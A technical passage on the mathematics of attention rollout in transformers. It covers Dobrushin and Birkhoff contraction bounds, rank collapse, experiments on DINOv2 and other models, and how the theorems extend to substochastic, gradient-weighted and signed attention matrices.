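κ(F) ≥ (n − 2)/(2(n − 1))

The overlap of rows i and k of F is at most ½ + ¼[A(k, i) + A(i, k) − A(i, i) − A(k, k)]. The bracketed term averages at most 2/(n − 1) over all pairs of tokens, so at least one pair has an overlap no larger than n/(2(n − 1)). Subtracting this from one gives the floor, which is 0.25 for three tokens and about 0.49 for 72. A bound that multiplies coefficients layer by layer therefore cannot show that the differences between rows of a long input shrink by much more than half per layer.

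An older bound uses only the smallest entry ε of A. Any two rows overlap by at least nε, so κ(A) ≤ 1 − nε. Some proofs that attention mixes tokens in the limit of infinite depth rely on such an ε, but the bound is loose at realistic sizes. Rola computed it for DINOv2, using attention averaged over heads and images. The bound exceeded the true coefficient by 24 to 41% per layer on average, depending on the model's size.

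### How fast rollout collapses in trained models

Biccari and colleagues tested their age-prediction models at depths from 3 to 20 layers, with 72 input variables. They averaged the rollout tables over the test set and computed the coefficient of the average. The last column of the table gives 2^(−L), where L is the number of layers.

| Layers | Measured κ | 2^(−L) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
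| 7 | 0.012 | 0.0078 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 |
| 15 | 0.000054 | 0.000031 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 |

The last column shows what rollout would give if every token attended equally to all tokens. In that case, each layer exactly halves the difference between any two rows. The measured values are only 1.4 to 1.8 times as large, so most of the decline comes from the factor of one half in the definition of rollout. If attention had a weight of 0.2 instead, 20 layers of uniform attention would give 0.8^20, or about 0.012, which is thousands of times the value in the table. Biccari and colleagues didn't measure the coefficient for untrained models, and they say their results don't isolate the effect of training.

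The average row v had an L1 distance from a uniform row of between 0.13 and 0.16 in trained models and about 0.018 in untrained ones. Training changes the common row, but even the trained row is close to uniform, since moving about 8% of its weight would make it uniform. Its ranking of variables was moderately stable, with a rank correlation of roughly 0.65 to 0.80 between training runs. On average, the ranking shared 50 to 78% of its top six variables with a gradient-based approximation to Shapley values, but across all 72 variables the two rankings were almost uncorrelated. These results are weak grounds for using the common row to rank variables by how much the model relies on them.

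Averaging over the test set makes the coefficient look smaller than it is for individual inputs. The coefficient of an average is at most the average of the coefficients, and it can be much lower if the direction in which rows differ varies between inputs.

### Rola's condition for an exact layerwise bound

The bound (1 + κ(A))/2 assumes that the identity and the attention matrix push two rows apart in the same direction. Rola worked out exactly when they do. The bound is an equality if and only if some pair of tokens i and j that has the largest distance in A also satisfies

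A(i, i) ≥ A(j, i) and A(j, j) ≥ A(i, j)

In words, each of the two tokens gives itself at least as much weight as the other token gives it.

To prove this, we subtract row j of F from row i. The identity adds ½ to the entry for token i, subtracts ½ from the entry for token j, and leaves all other entries unchanged. Adding ½ to a number increases its absolute value by ½ only if the number is nonnegative, which requires A(i, i) − A(j, i) ≥ 0. Likewise, subtracting ½ increases the absolute value by ½ only if A(i, j) − A(j, j) ≤ 0. A pair therefore reaches the bound exactly when it has the largest distance in A and satisfies both inequalities.

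The upper bound on κ(F) is least accurate for the two-token swap, A = [0, 1; 1, 0]. The rows of A have no overlap, so κ(A) = 1 and the bound is also 1. But every entry of F = (I + A)/2 is ½, so κ(F) = 0. Because each token gives all its weight to the other, averaging with the identity cancels the whole difference between the rows.

Failures this large occur only when attention weights are large. Rola shows that the gap is at most half the sum of the amounts by which the two inequalities fail, and each amount is no larger than a single entry of A. The condition fails for about three quarters of 256-token matrices with rows drawn uniformly at random, but the median gap is only 0.5% of κ(A)/2, the part of the bound that depends on attention.

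### How often trained models meet the condition

Random matrices meet the condition in 24–30% of cases. If the random model gives each token extra weight on itself and on one shared token, as trained attention often does, the figure rises to 58–63%.

Rola then tested the head-averaged attention matrix of every layer for each input. The image models processed 512 photographs and the language models 512 passages of 128 tokens. The image models are several versions of DINOv2 and two classifiers trained on labelled images, DeiT-B and ViT-B/16. RoBERTa and DistilBERT are relatives of BERT, and FT-Transformer is designed for tables of numbers. Each percentage in the table is the share of pairs of an input and a layer that meet the condition. To test only the content tokens, which are image patches, words or table columns, Rola deleted the special tokens from each matrix and rescaled the rows to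 sum to one.

| Model | Content tokens only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 100% | 91.2% |
| DINOv2, base | 99.9% | 83.8% |
| DINOv2, large | 99.98% | 81.9% |
| DINOv2, base, without registers | 99.95% | 97.4% |
| DeiT-B | 90.9% | 90.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 64.4% | 64.1% |
| RoBERTa | 99.7% | 89.7% |
| DistilBERT | 100% | 96.8% |
| FT-Transformer, house prices, 3 blocks | 18.7% | 16.1% |
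| FT-Transformer, house prices, 6 blocks | 11.3% | 9.8% |
| FT-Transformer, particle physics, 3 blocks | 44.4% | 32.3% |

In DINOv2 and the language models, nearly all failures involve special tokens, namely the class token, separators, or registers (extra learned vectors that correspond to no part of the image). An attention sink can cause a failure if it belongs to the most distant pair, because it receives more attention weight from the other token than from itself. In the two supervised image classifiers, the failures are instead among ordinary patches and occur in the later layers, from layer 7 of 12 onwards in ViT-B/16. Rola has no explanation for this pattern.

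Most failures are small. In the median failure, the bound overstates the part that depends on attention by 1.6% for DeiT-B, 3.7% for ViT-B/16 and 5% for the physics data. The overstatement is 23 to 38% for the house-price models, which have larger individual weights because they have only nine tokens.

The result also depends on whether we average over inputs before or after the test. In ViT-B/16, the attention matrix averaged over all images meets the condition at layers 7 to 11, although the matrices for 27% to 88% of individual images don't meet it at those layers.

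The percentages are useful only for deciding whether a sharper layerwise estimate could improve the depth bound, and for DINOv2 it could not. They don't measure model quality or how much the layers mix tokens. If a layer fails the condition, its rollout factor brings the rows closer together than the bound implies.

### Why the depth bound can be far too large

In the running example, the layerwise bound is exact in both layers. In A1, the rows for positions 1 and 3 do not overlap, so κ(A1) = 1 and the bound for F1 is 1. In A2, the largest distance between rows is 0.6, reached by positions 1 and 2 among others, so the bound for F2 is (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8. Comparing the rows of F1 and F2 directly gives the same coefficients, so the depth bound is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. The true coefficient of R is 0.6, and the gap of 0.2 comes entirely from multiplying the coefficients.

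The product is too large because it multiplies the largest distance in each layer, and those distances belong to different pairs of positions. In F2, positions 1 and 2 are 0.8 apart because they divide 0.8 of their weight differently between positions 1 and 2 of the layer below. But rows 1 and 2 of F1 are only 0.6 apart, so the distance in R is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Positions 1 and 3 are 0.6 apart in F2 and 1 apart in F1, so their distance in R is 0.6, which is the maximum.

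This mismatch can make the bound useless. In an example with four tokens, tokens 1 and 2 give all their weight to each other in layer 1, and so do tokens 3 and 4. In layer 2, the pairs are 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Both factors have a coefficient of 1 and both layers meet Rola's condition, so the depth bound is 1. But the product has ¼ in every cell, so its coefficient is 0. A small bound proves that the rows nearly agree, but the rows can also agree when the bound is large, even if the estimate for every layer is exact.

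Rola found large gaps in real models too. For the small, base and large versions of DINOv2 with registers, the average bound over 512 images was 0.44, 0.36 and 0.065. The coefficients of the averaged rollouts were 0.093, 0.075 and 0.0022, so the bound was about 5 to 30 times larger. Some of this gap comes from averaging over images.

Because the coefficient depends only on the most distant pair of rows, it can reflect two unusual tokens rather than the whole input. Excluding one register or class token lowered it by as much as 0.16 at about half the layers of each DINOv2 model, in attention averaged over heads and images. Causal masks have a similar effect. Token 1 gives all its weight to itself, so its row overlaps with any other row only by the weight that row gives to token 1. A single position that gives no weight to token 1 therefore makes κ(A) equal to one, as position 3 does in A1.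 For this reason, Rola tested no decoder-only models.

### Rank collapse in networks without residual connections

Researchers studied collapse in the token vectors themselves before anyone applied the Dobrushin coefficient to rollout. *Attention is Not All You Need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) analysed attention-only networks, without residual connections or feed-forward blocks. As depth grows, all token vectors converge to the same vector, so the matrix of token vectors approaches rank one. The convergence is doubly exponential, much faster than that of a product of fixed row-stochastic matrices.

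Lapenna, Fioresi and Gharesifard (2026), in *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis*, prove a bound that makes the speed easy to understand. Let r measure how far the token vectors are from their average. If the attention scores are small, one head without a residual connection leaves a distance of at most

r′ ≤ c r³

where c depends on the head's weights, the number of tokens and the size of the keys. One factor of r comes from the query and one from the key. If the tokens are nearly alike, their scores are nearly equal, so the weights differ from uniform by an amount proportional to r². Uniform weights would give every position the same average, so differences between positions survive only through this deviation, multiplied by the differences among the vectors, which supply the third r. With c = 1, a distance of 0.1 becomes 0.001 after one layer, 10^(−9) after two and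 10^(−27) after three. The bound only forces the distance to shrink if cr² is below one, so it says most about tokens that are already fairly similar.

Lapenna and colleagues derived this bound for doubly stochastic attention, in which every row and column of each attention matrix sums to one. They produce these matrices with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which alternately rescales rows and columns until both sum to one. The uniform distribution is stationary for every such matrix, so if their product converges to a matrix with identical rows, those rows must be uniform. Averaging with the identity preserves the row and column sums, so every column of the rollout table also sums to one at any depth. The column-sum scores that Biccari and colleagues use would then be the same for all tokens, whatever the model had learned.

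Doubly stochastic attention therefore collapses at a doubly exponential rate, as softmax attention does. Lapenna and colleagues compared the two by training transformers from scratch with each kind of attention on news articles, handwritten digits, and photographs of cats and dogs. They picked one head at random from each of several layers, multiplied the heads' attention matrices, and measured how far the product was from the nearest rank-one matrix. Over products of up to eight matrices, doubly stochastic attention stayed further from rank one than softmax for 98.6% of samples on news, 78.8% on cats and dogs, and 65.5% on digits.

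This advantage disappeared for random matrices, so it must depend on how the matrices in a trained model relate to one another. It also mostly did not extend to the token vectors, which depend on the value-output maps as well as the attention matrices. The vectors stayed clearly more distinct under doubly stochastic attention only in the news model, and the two kinds of attention behaved very similarly on both image tasks.

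Residual connections prevented early collapse in all of these models. When Lapenna and colleagues switched them off, the token vectors became alike almost at once. This fits the path expansion of a transformer, in which a residual connection lets a path skip a layer, so the product along many paths includes only a few attention matrices. However, these models had been trained with residual connections, and a model trained without them might learn weights that keep its token vectors further apart.

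### Why a collapsed rollout does not mean a collapsed network

The large DINOv2 model has 24 layers and an averaged rollout coefficient of 0.0022. If rollout described it accurately, all its patches would end up with almost the same mixture of the image. But Rola points out that its patch vectors work well for labelling individual pixels and estimating the depth of each point in a scene, which would be impossible if the patches had become interchangeable. The parts of the network that rollout leaves out or misrepresents must therefore keep the patches distinct.

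The models that predict age are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. They explained about 69% of the variance at every depth, while the coefficient fell by a factor of about 100,000 between 3 and 20 layers. But these models average their final vectors to predict a single number, so they could do well even if those vectors were all alike.

Rollout can collapse without the differences between tokens disappearing, even if all of its assumptions hold. Suppose every token attends equally to all tokens and the value-output map is the identity. Each layer then adds the average token vector to every token's vector, which doubles the average but leaves the difference between any two tokens unchanged. After 20 layers, the average is about a million times its original length. Rollout divides everything by 2^20, so its coefficient on the differences is tiny, even though the differences in the model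 are still their original size.

One more attention head could recover the differences between token vectors. If it attends equally to all tokens and its value-output map reverses the sign of every vector, it subtracts the average and leaves only those differences. Rollout uses only the attention weights, which are uniform here, so it treats this layer as more mixing and halves the coefficient again.

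## Which theorems survive when attention matrices are not stochastic

The convergence theorems for rollout assume every attention matrix is row-stochastic. Some models compute attention weights that are negative or that sum to less than one. Analysts also replace the recorded weights with other numbers, such as weights multiplied by gradients, to include effects that rollout ignores. Much of the theory still applies to such matrices, because most of the proofs use only some properties of a stochastic matrix, such as non-negative entries or equal row sums.

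### Rows that sum to less than one

A matrix is substochastic if its entries are non-negative and no row sums to more than one. An analyst creates one by deleting a token's row and column without rescaling the remaining weights. Some recent language models produce substochastic matrices themselves. In gpt-oss, a pair of models that OpenAI released in 2025, each attention head has a learned bias in the denominator of the softmax, according to OpenAI's *gpt oss* model card. If z_j is the score for token j and s is the head's learned number, the weight on token j is

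e^(z_j) / (e^s + Σ_k e^(z_k))

*Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces the idea to Miller's 2023 proposal, Off-by-One attention, which adds a fixed constant to the denominator. MiMo-V2-Flash uses the same learned term as gpt-oss, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026).

Suppose the exponentials of two scores are 4 and 1. Ordinary softmax gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the denominator also includes e^s = 5, the weights become 0.4 and 0.1. Their ratio is still four to one, but the head adds half as much to the receiving token. Adding the same number to both scores has no effect on ordinary softmax, but here it changes the tokens' total weight, as *Heads of Security* (2026) points out.

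The model discards the other half of the weight before multiplying by the value vectors and does not rescale the rest. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes this as a "skip" option and notes that gpt-oss attaches no value vector to the extra term.

To apply Markov chain theory to a substochastic matrix, we can add an absorbing state, which the walker can enter but never leave. From token i, the walker goes there with the missing probability, one minus the sum of row i. With **1** for a column of ones, the enlarged matrix is

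Â = [A, **1** − A**1**; 0, 1]

and the product of two layers is

Â2 Â1 = [A2 A1, **1** − A2 A1**1**; 0, 1]

The upper-left block is the original product, so adding the state doesn't change any path sum. The last column contains the probability that the walker was lost in either layer. The enlarged matrices are row-stochastic, so the theorems about products of stochastic matrices apply to them.

In the running example, suppose an extra denominator term takes half of position 3's attention weight in layer 2, leaving [0.4, 0, 0.1]. The third row of the rollout factor becomes [0.2, 0, 0.55], and the third row of the product is [0.20, 0.22, 0.33], with 0.25 in the absorbing state. Dividing by the remaining 0.75 gives shares of about [0.27, 0.29, 0.44]. These shares are correct if the value-output maps are the identity, because position 3 then ends up with 0.8x_1 + 0.88x_2 + 1.32x_3. If we instead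 rescale the attention row to sum to one before multiplying, we get the old answer of [0.40, 0.24, 0.36], which ranks token 1 first instead of last.

Deleted tokens need more care, because a walk can pass through a deleted position and come back. Under a causal mask this can't happen with token 1, which attends only to itself. Deleting it from both rollout factors of the running example leaves a product with rows [0.48, 0] and [0.24, 0.36]. The missing amounts, 0.52 and 0.40, are token 1's rollout shares. But if we delete token 2 from both of the unmasked matrices in the previous section, B1 = [0.9, 0.1; 0.5, 0.5] and B2 = [0.5, 0.5; 0.1, 0.9], position 1's weight on token 1 is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, although its true share is 0.70. The missing 0.25 belongs to walks that go through position 2 and end at token 1. It is safer to multiply the complete matrices and delete the column afterwards.

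Convergence also means something different once there is an absorbing state. If every row of each rollout factor sums to 0.9, a walk has only an 8% chance of still being among the tokens after 24 layers. The rows of the enlarged product then nearly agree, because almost every walk has ended in the same added state. This doesn't show that the positions draw on the same input tokens. To check that, we have to divide each row's token entries by their sum before comparing rows.

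Parasnis and colleagues call a sequence of substochastic matrices approximately stochastic if its total loss, summed over all rows and layers, is finite. If the sequence also meets the conditions of their theorem for stochastic matrices, each token's weight on itself in the product stays above a fixed positive number at any depth. A sequence that loses 10% at every layer is not approximately stochastic, because its total loss grows without limit.

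### Gradient weights and other non-negative matrices

One version of Generalized Attention Flow multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and replaces negative products with zero. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht draw on work by Barkan and colleagues and by Chefer and colleagues for this version. If a head has weights of 0.8 and 0.2 with gradients of −0.5 and 3, the entries become 0 and 0.6. The entries are never negative, but a row can have any nonnegative total.

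The same is true if we multiply attention weights by the lengths of the vectors they carry, as Kobayashi and colleagues did. Some models also replace softmax with ReLU, which keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026), a small ReLU model reached about the same accuracy as its softmax counterpart.

Gradient weights depend on the units of the output. Multiplying all class scores by 100 multiplies every gradient by 100 and leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged. But it can change the attribution if we add the identity to each matrix to represent the residual connection. Suppose every gradient in the running example equals g, so each layer's matrix is I + gA. The third row of the product is

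[0.8g + 0.8g², 0.8g + 0.16g², 1 + 0.4g + 0.04g²]

Increasing g from 0.1 to 10 raises token 1's share of the total from 7% to 73% and lowers token 3's from 86% to 7%. Each gradient already measures an edge's effect on the final output, so a product over 12 layers multiplies 12 sensitivities of the same output. The product may still give a useful ranking, but we can't read its entries as contributions to the score.

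### Perron-Frobenius without unit row sums

The Perron-Frobenius theorem describes the powers of a single non-negative matrix A. Let r be the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of A. According to *Economic Networks* (Stachurski and Sargent, 2022), r is itself an eigenvalue, with non-negative left and right eigenvectors. If A is irreducible, r is positive, both eigenvectors have only positive entries, and each is unique up to a constant multiple. If some power of A has only positive entries, r^(−m) A^m converges as m grows to a matrix whose rows are all multiples of the left eigenvector.

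The leading eigenvalue r of a matrix A always lies between the smallest and largest row sums of A. Let v be the left eigenvector, scaled so that its entries sum to one. Adding up the entries on both sides of vA = rv shows that r is the average of the row sums, weighted by v. Stochastic matrices have r = 1 because all of their row sums are one.

For example, A = [1, 2; 3, 2] has row sums of 3 and 5 and eigenvalues of 4 and −1. For the eigenvalue 4, the left eigenvector is [0.5, 0.5] and the right eigenvector is [2, 3]. After many steps, each row's weight is split equally between the two tokens, while the row totals grow fourfold per step and stay in a ratio of two to three. The left eigenvector can therefore replace the stationary distribution as a ranking of tokens. The right eigenvector, which is constant for a stochastic matrix, here gives the relative sizes of the row totals.

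PageRank's series of discounted walks also needs an adjustment. Its terms are multiples of β^m A^m, and by the Neumann series lemma in *Economic Networks*, the sum converges if βr is below one. A discount of β = 0.85 makes the series converge for any stochastic matrix, but in this example βr is 3.4, so the series diverges and we would need β below 0.25.

Masked matrices are reducible, so only the weaker form of the Perron-Frobenius theorem applies. Krishna (2003), in *Formation and Destruction of Autocatalytic Sets in an Evolving Network Model*, states that a leading eigenvalue and non-negative eigenvectors still exist in this case, but the eigenvectors can contain zeros and need not be unique. For example, if two unmasked tokens each attend only to themselves with weight 0.5, every vector is an eigenvector. Krishna also states that reducing or deleting entries of any non-negative matrix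 can never raise its leading eigenvalue. Removing small weights to save computation therefore can't make the matrix's powers grow faster.

Under a causal mask, the leading eigenvalue is the largest weight that any token gives to itself. With softmax attention this is always token 1's weight of one, but gradient weighting can give a later token the largest value. For example, G = [0.2, 0; 0.5, 0.6] has a leading eigenvalue of 0.6 and a corresponding left eigenvector of [5/9, 4/9]. As m grows, the proportions in the second row of G^m approach this eigenvector, but the first row keeps all its weight on token 1 because the mask prevents token 1 from attending to token 2. The proportions in the two rows therefore never agree, even though the leading eigenvector is unique.

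### Birkhoff's theorem and the causal mask

Birkhoff's contraction theorem covers products of different matrices, and it works for any row sums because it compares only proportions. It uses the Hilbert metric, which *Consensus in non-commutative spaces* (2010) defines for two positive vectors x and y as

d(x, y) = log [max_i (x_i / y_i) / min_i (x_i / y_i)]

The distance between [2, 3] and [20, 30] is zero, since one is a multiple of the other. For a matrix A with only positive entries, the theorem guarantees that

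d(Ax, Ay) ≤ tanh(Δ/4) d(x, y)

where Δ is the largest distance between any two outputs of A. We can compute it as

Δ = max log [A(i, k) A(j, l) / (A(j, k) A(i, l))]

over all choices of rows i and j and columns k and l. If we multiply a row by some number, that number appears once above the line and once below it, so it cancels. A column factor cancels in the same way. The matrix [1, 2; 3, 2] has Δ = log 3 and a coefficient of about 0.27, which is slightly more than 0.25, the ratio of its two eigenvalues in absolute value.

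The formula gives a simple bound for softmax attention. Each weight is the exponential of a score divided by the row's denominator. The denominators cancel in Δ, which is therefore the largest value of z_ik + z_jl − z_jk − z_il. If all scores lie between −1 and 1, Δ is at most 4 and the coefficient is at most tanh(1), or about 0.76. Adding an extra term to the denominator does not change Δ.

The coefficients of successive layers multiply, so if they all stay below a fixed number less than one, the rows of the product converge to the same proportions. But the residual connection makes this bound weak. For 100 tokens with uniform attention, the rollout factor has a Birkhoff coefficient of 100/102, or 0.98, and 12 such layers give a bound of 0.79. The Dobrushin coefficient of the same factor is 0.5, and after 12 layers it is 1/4096. Birkhoff's theorem is more general, but its bound can be much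 weaker where the Dobrushin coefficient also applies.

A causal mask makes the theorem uninformative. If a column has a zero in one row and a positive entry in another, the ratio in the formula can be infinite. *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures* (2023) assigns a coefficient of one in that case, so the distance can't grow but might not shrink. Multiplying more layers doesn't help, because a product of lower triangular matrices is also lower triangular. Half of gpt-oss's layers add more zeros because they attend only within a window of 128 tokens.

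*Projective convergence of columns for inhomogeneous products of matrices with nonnegative entries* (2009) extends the coefficient to matrices that contain zeros. The extended version is below one only if the positive entries fill a rectangular block. Under a causal mask they fill a triangle, so the extended coefficient is also one, and convergence must be proved another way.

### Normalising the rows can reverse a ranking

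Analysts could avoid these complications by dividing every row by its sum, so that each layer is stochastic again. This can change which token comes first. Consider a top node that gives a weight of 1 to each of two nodes, j and k. Node j gives 6 to token a and 4 to token b, and node k gives 1 to token b. Adding up the path products gives

- token a: 1 × 6 = 6
- token b: 1 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 5

After we normalise each row, the top node gives 0.5 to j and 0.5 to k. Node j gives 0.6 to a and 0.4 to b, and k gives all its weight to b. The totals are now

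- token a: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3
- token b: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7

Token b now ranks above token a because j passes on ten times as much as k, and normalisation removed that difference. Dividing only the final row by its total would keep the original order, with shares of 6/11 for a and 5/11 for b.

This can happen with actual attention weights if the softmax has an extra denominator term. Suppose the top position gives 0.5 to each of j and k, j gives 0.6 to a and 0.4 to b, and k gives 0.1 to b, with the rest of k's weight going to the extra term. Without residual connections, the path totals are 0.3 for a and 0.25 for b. Rescaling k's row to sum to 1 raises b's total to 0.7, because it treats a head that contributed almost nothing as if it had contributed fully. The unnormalised product is therefore the right one for gpt-oss. For gradient weights, the totals don't measure contribution in this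 way, so the choice between the two orders is a convention that a study should report.

It is possible to get a stochastic matrix at every layer without changing the final shares. *A note on certain ergodicity coefficients* (2013) describes a rescaling of a single non-negative matrix, with one factor per token taken from the leading eigenvector, that makes all the column sums equal. A similar idea works for the rows of several different matrices. Let u_ℓ(i) be the total weight of all paths from position i after layer ℓ down to the inputs, so that u_0 = **1** and u_ℓ = A_ℓ u_(ℓ−1). If all these totals are positive, we can define

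P_ℓ(i, j) = A_ℓ(i, j) u_(ℓ−1)(j) / u_ℓ(i)

Each row of P_ℓ sums to one, by the definition of u_ℓ. When we multiply the layers, the intermediate totals cancel, so the product has entries R(i, j)/u_L(i), where R is the unnormalised product. These entries are the final shares. In the example, the paths below j have total weight 10 and those below k have total weight 1, so the walker goes to j with probability 10/11. It then ends at a with probability 10/11 × 0.6 = 6/11, which matches a's final share. The Markov chain theorems apply to the matrices P_ℓ, although each matrix depends on all the layers beneath it.

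Attention flow needs no normalisation, because the max-flow min-cut theorem requires only non-negative capacities, so Azarkhalili and Libbrecht could use gradient weights as capacities. The flow may still rank tokens differently from the path products. In the original example, at most 1 unit can flow to token a through j, while token b can receive 1 unit through each of j and k, so b ranks first under maximum flow even before normalisation. Token a's flow of 1 is below its path total of 6, which is possible only because some rows sum to more than one.

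### Negative weights with equal row sums

Negative weights arise in differential attention. In *Differential Transformer* (2024), each head computes two softmax matrices, P and Q, and uses

D = P − λQ

The subtraction is meant to cancel noise that the two matrices share. If a row of P is [0.7, 0.3], the matching row of Q is [0.2, 0.8] and λ is 0.5, the corresponding row of D is [0.6, −0.1]. Every row of D sums to 1 − λ. The heads of a layer have the same λ, so the rows of their average also sum to 1 − λ.

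λ is a learned number, and it can exceed one. *AFA-Net* (2026), which applies differential attention to brain recordings, computes λ as a difference of two exponentials plus a constant, a formula with no upper limit. In a model for planning routes, *Learning to Solve Compositional Geometry Routing Problems* (2026) reports trained values for eight heads between 0.22 and 1.04. The rows of these heads therefore sum to between 0.78 and −0.04. Normalising the last of them would divide by about −0.04, which reverses the sign of every weight and makes it more than 20 times larger.

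The Dobrushin coefficient κ(A), half the largest L1 distance between two rows of A, works for such matrices because it needs equal row sums rather than non-negative entries. If two rows have the same sum, the positive and negative entries of their difference have equal total size, which is at most κ(A). Any two entries of Ax therefore differ by at most κ(A) times the gap between the largest and smallest entries of x. *Some properties of ergodicity coefficients with applications in spectral graph theory* (Marsli and Hall, 2019) shows that most of the familiar properties carry over. Every eigenvalue has absolute value at most κ(A), except possibly the common row sum when that eigenvalue is not repeated. If A has equal row sums, κ(AB) is at most κ(A)κ(B), whatever the rows of B sum to.

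The inequality κ(AB) ≤ κ(A)κ(B), where κ is the Dobrushin coefficient, can fail if A has unequal row sums, even when no entry is negative. Let A = [1, 0; 0, 2] and let every entry of B be 0.5. The rows of B are identical, so κ(B) = 0. But AB has the rows [0.5, 0.5] and [1, 1], so κ(AB) = 0.5. These rows have the same proportions but different totals, and the difference in totals makes κ(AB) positive. Marsli and Hall give a larger example with negative entries, in which the coefficient of the product is 22.5 and the product of the coefficients is 6.

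With negative entries, however, κ can exceed one. Suppose λ = 1/3 and there are two tokens, each of which gives practically all of its first softmax to itself and all of its second to the other. The rows of D are [1, −1/3] and [−1/3, 1]. Dividing by their common sum of 2/3, which is harmless here because every row has the same sum, gives

M = [1.5, −0.5; −0.5, 1.5]

The eigenvalues of M are 1 and 2, and κ(M) = 2. Applying M leaves the average of the two tokens unchanged and doubles their difference. After ten layers, the first row of the product is [512.5, −511.5], which still sums to one. Averaging each layer with the identity reduces the growth factor from 2 to 1.5, so the difference still grows about 130-fold over 12 layers.

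For differential attention in general, the triangle inequality gives κ(D) ≤ κ(P) + λκ(Q) ≤ 1 + λ for λ ≥ 0. *Differential Transformer* cites a proof that the mechanism "effectively resolves rank collapse". The coefficient shows that subtraction can push tokens apart, which an average with non-negative weights cannot do. But collapse is still possible, because if P and Q are both uniform, all the rows of D are identical and κ(D) is zero.

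### What cancellation does to path sums and eigenvectors

Multiplying weights along paths and adding the results still gives the exact coefficients of a linear model when some weights are negative. But the coefficients are no longer shares, because paths can cancel. In the running example with sign-reversing heads, position 3's coefficients of 0, −0.64 and 0.64 sum to zero, so dividing by their sum cannot turn them into shares.

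To see how much cancellation occurs, we can separate each matrix into its positive part P and the size of its negative part N, so that A = P − N, and form the non-negative matrix

S = [P, N; N, P]

This is equivalent to giving each token a positive and a negative copy, with negative weights linking the two kinds of copy. In a product of such matrices, the upper-left block sums the paths with a positive product, and the upper-right block sums those with a negative product. Their difference is the original signed product. For two layers of D from above, position 1's coefficient on token 2 is −2/3 and comes entirely from negative paths, while its coefficient on itself is 1 + 1/9 and comes from two positive paths. S is non-negative, so Perron-Frobenius and max-flow min-cut apply to it, although its rows can sum to more than one.

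The Perron-Frobenius theorem fails for the signed matrix itself because its proof requires the matrix to preserve order, meaning that raising an input never lowers an output. Non-negative matrices have this property, but a weight of −1/3 on token 2 violates it, since raising token 2's value then lowers the output. *Generalizing Perron–Frobenius Theory and Eigenvector-Based Centralities to Networks with Complex Edge Weights* (Tian, Porter and Böttcher, 2026) reviews extensions of the theorem to signed matrices. One extension covers eventually positive matrices, whose powers have only positive entries from some exponent onwards.

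The matrix [−0.1, 1.1; 0.5, 0.5] meets the condition, because its square is [0.56, 0.44; 0.20, 0.80] and all higher powers are positive too. Its eigenvalues are 1 and −0.6, and the rows of its powers converge to [0.3125, 0.6875], as those of a stochastic matrix would. M does not meet the condition, because every power of M has negative entries. The condition concerns powers of a single matrix, so when it holds it could justify a TokenRank-style score for one signed head, but not a product over different layers.

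For matrices with both negative entries and unequal row sums, little survives beyond the matrix algebra and an upper bound. Linear attention that uses the raw dot product of query and key as the weight can produce such matrices. If we replace every entry with its absolute value and multiply the matrices, each entry of the result is at least as large as the absolute value of the corresponding entry in the original product. This bound can be very loose because it adds the magnitudes of paths that cancel in the original product.

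### A matrix on every edge

Lin and colleagues' formula for a multi-head layer assigns each edge a matrix O(i, j) as well as an attention weight. Path sums remain valid if we multiply the matrices in the right order, but the norms of the paths' contributions do not simply add.

Suppose two paths lead from an input token to the same position. One multiplies the token's vector by 0.3, and the other multiplies it by 0.4 and rotates it by some angle. If the original vector has length 1, the combined contribution has length 0.7 when the angle is zero, 0.5 when it is 90 degrees, and 0.1 when it is 180 degrees, even though the scalar weights are the same in all three cases.

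This rules out applying the eigenvector theorems directly. Complex weights are the simplest example of a matrix on each edge, because a complex number can represent a rotation and a change of length in two dimensions. Tian and colleagues point out that Perron-Frobenius does not apply directly even to complex weights, and they work with special classes of complex matrices that still have a suitable leading eigenvector.

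A useful upper bound does survive. Let G_ℓ(i, j) be the most by which layer ℓ's combined map from position j to position i, Σ_h A_h(i, j) W_h, can lengthen any vector. If the attention weights are fixed and the model has no normalisation or feed-forward blocks, the total map from input token j to final position i can lengthen a vector by at most entry (i, j) of

(I + G_L) ⋯ (I + G_2)(I + G_1)

The proof uses the facts that applying two maps in succession multiplies a vector's length by at most the product of their individual limits, and that the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. Within this simplified model, a small entry therefore guarantees a small influence, but a large entry does not guarantee a large one. In the example with two paths, the bound is 0.7 whatever the angle. With a single head whose map preserves length, G is the attention matrix, and the bound is rollout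 before halving.

Lin and colleagues also examine when attention fits the theory of the connection Laplacian, an operator that measures how much each vector differs from the transported average of its neighbours. The classical theory guarantees that a certain energy, built from these differences, is never negative. It requires the maps to preserve lengths and angles, and the map from i to j to undo the map from j to i. The average attention matrix A must also be reversible, which means that its stationary distribution π satisfies

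π_i A(i, j) = π_j A(j, i)

for every pair of tokens. Under a causal mask, token 2 attends to token 1 and gets nothing back, so the equation forces π_2 to be zero. The same argument applies to every later token, so the condition can hold only with all the weight on token 1.

### Matrix classes and theorems

The table lists what holds for each class of matrix. "Positive" means that every entry is above zero. A causal mask sets some entries to zero, so Birkhoff's theorem does not apply to masked matrices in any row of the table.

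| Matrix class | Path sums | Perron-Frobenius | Birkhoff contraction | Dobrushin bound | Max-flow min-cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row-stochastic | Shares | Yes, leading eigenvalue 1 | If positive | Yes, at most 1 | Yes, flow at least the path sum |
| Substochastic | Shares, with the rest in an absorbing state | Yes, leading eigenvalue at most 1 | If positive | With the absorbing state added | Yes, flow at least the path sum |
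| Non-negative, any row sums | Totals, or shares after dividing the final row | Yes, leading eigenvalue between the smallest and largest row sums | If positive | Only with equal row sums, or after rescaling by path totals | Yes, but flow can be below the path sum |
| Signed, equal row sums | Net coefficients | Only in special cases, such as eventually positive matrices | No | Yes, but can exceed 1 | Only after separating positive and negative parts |
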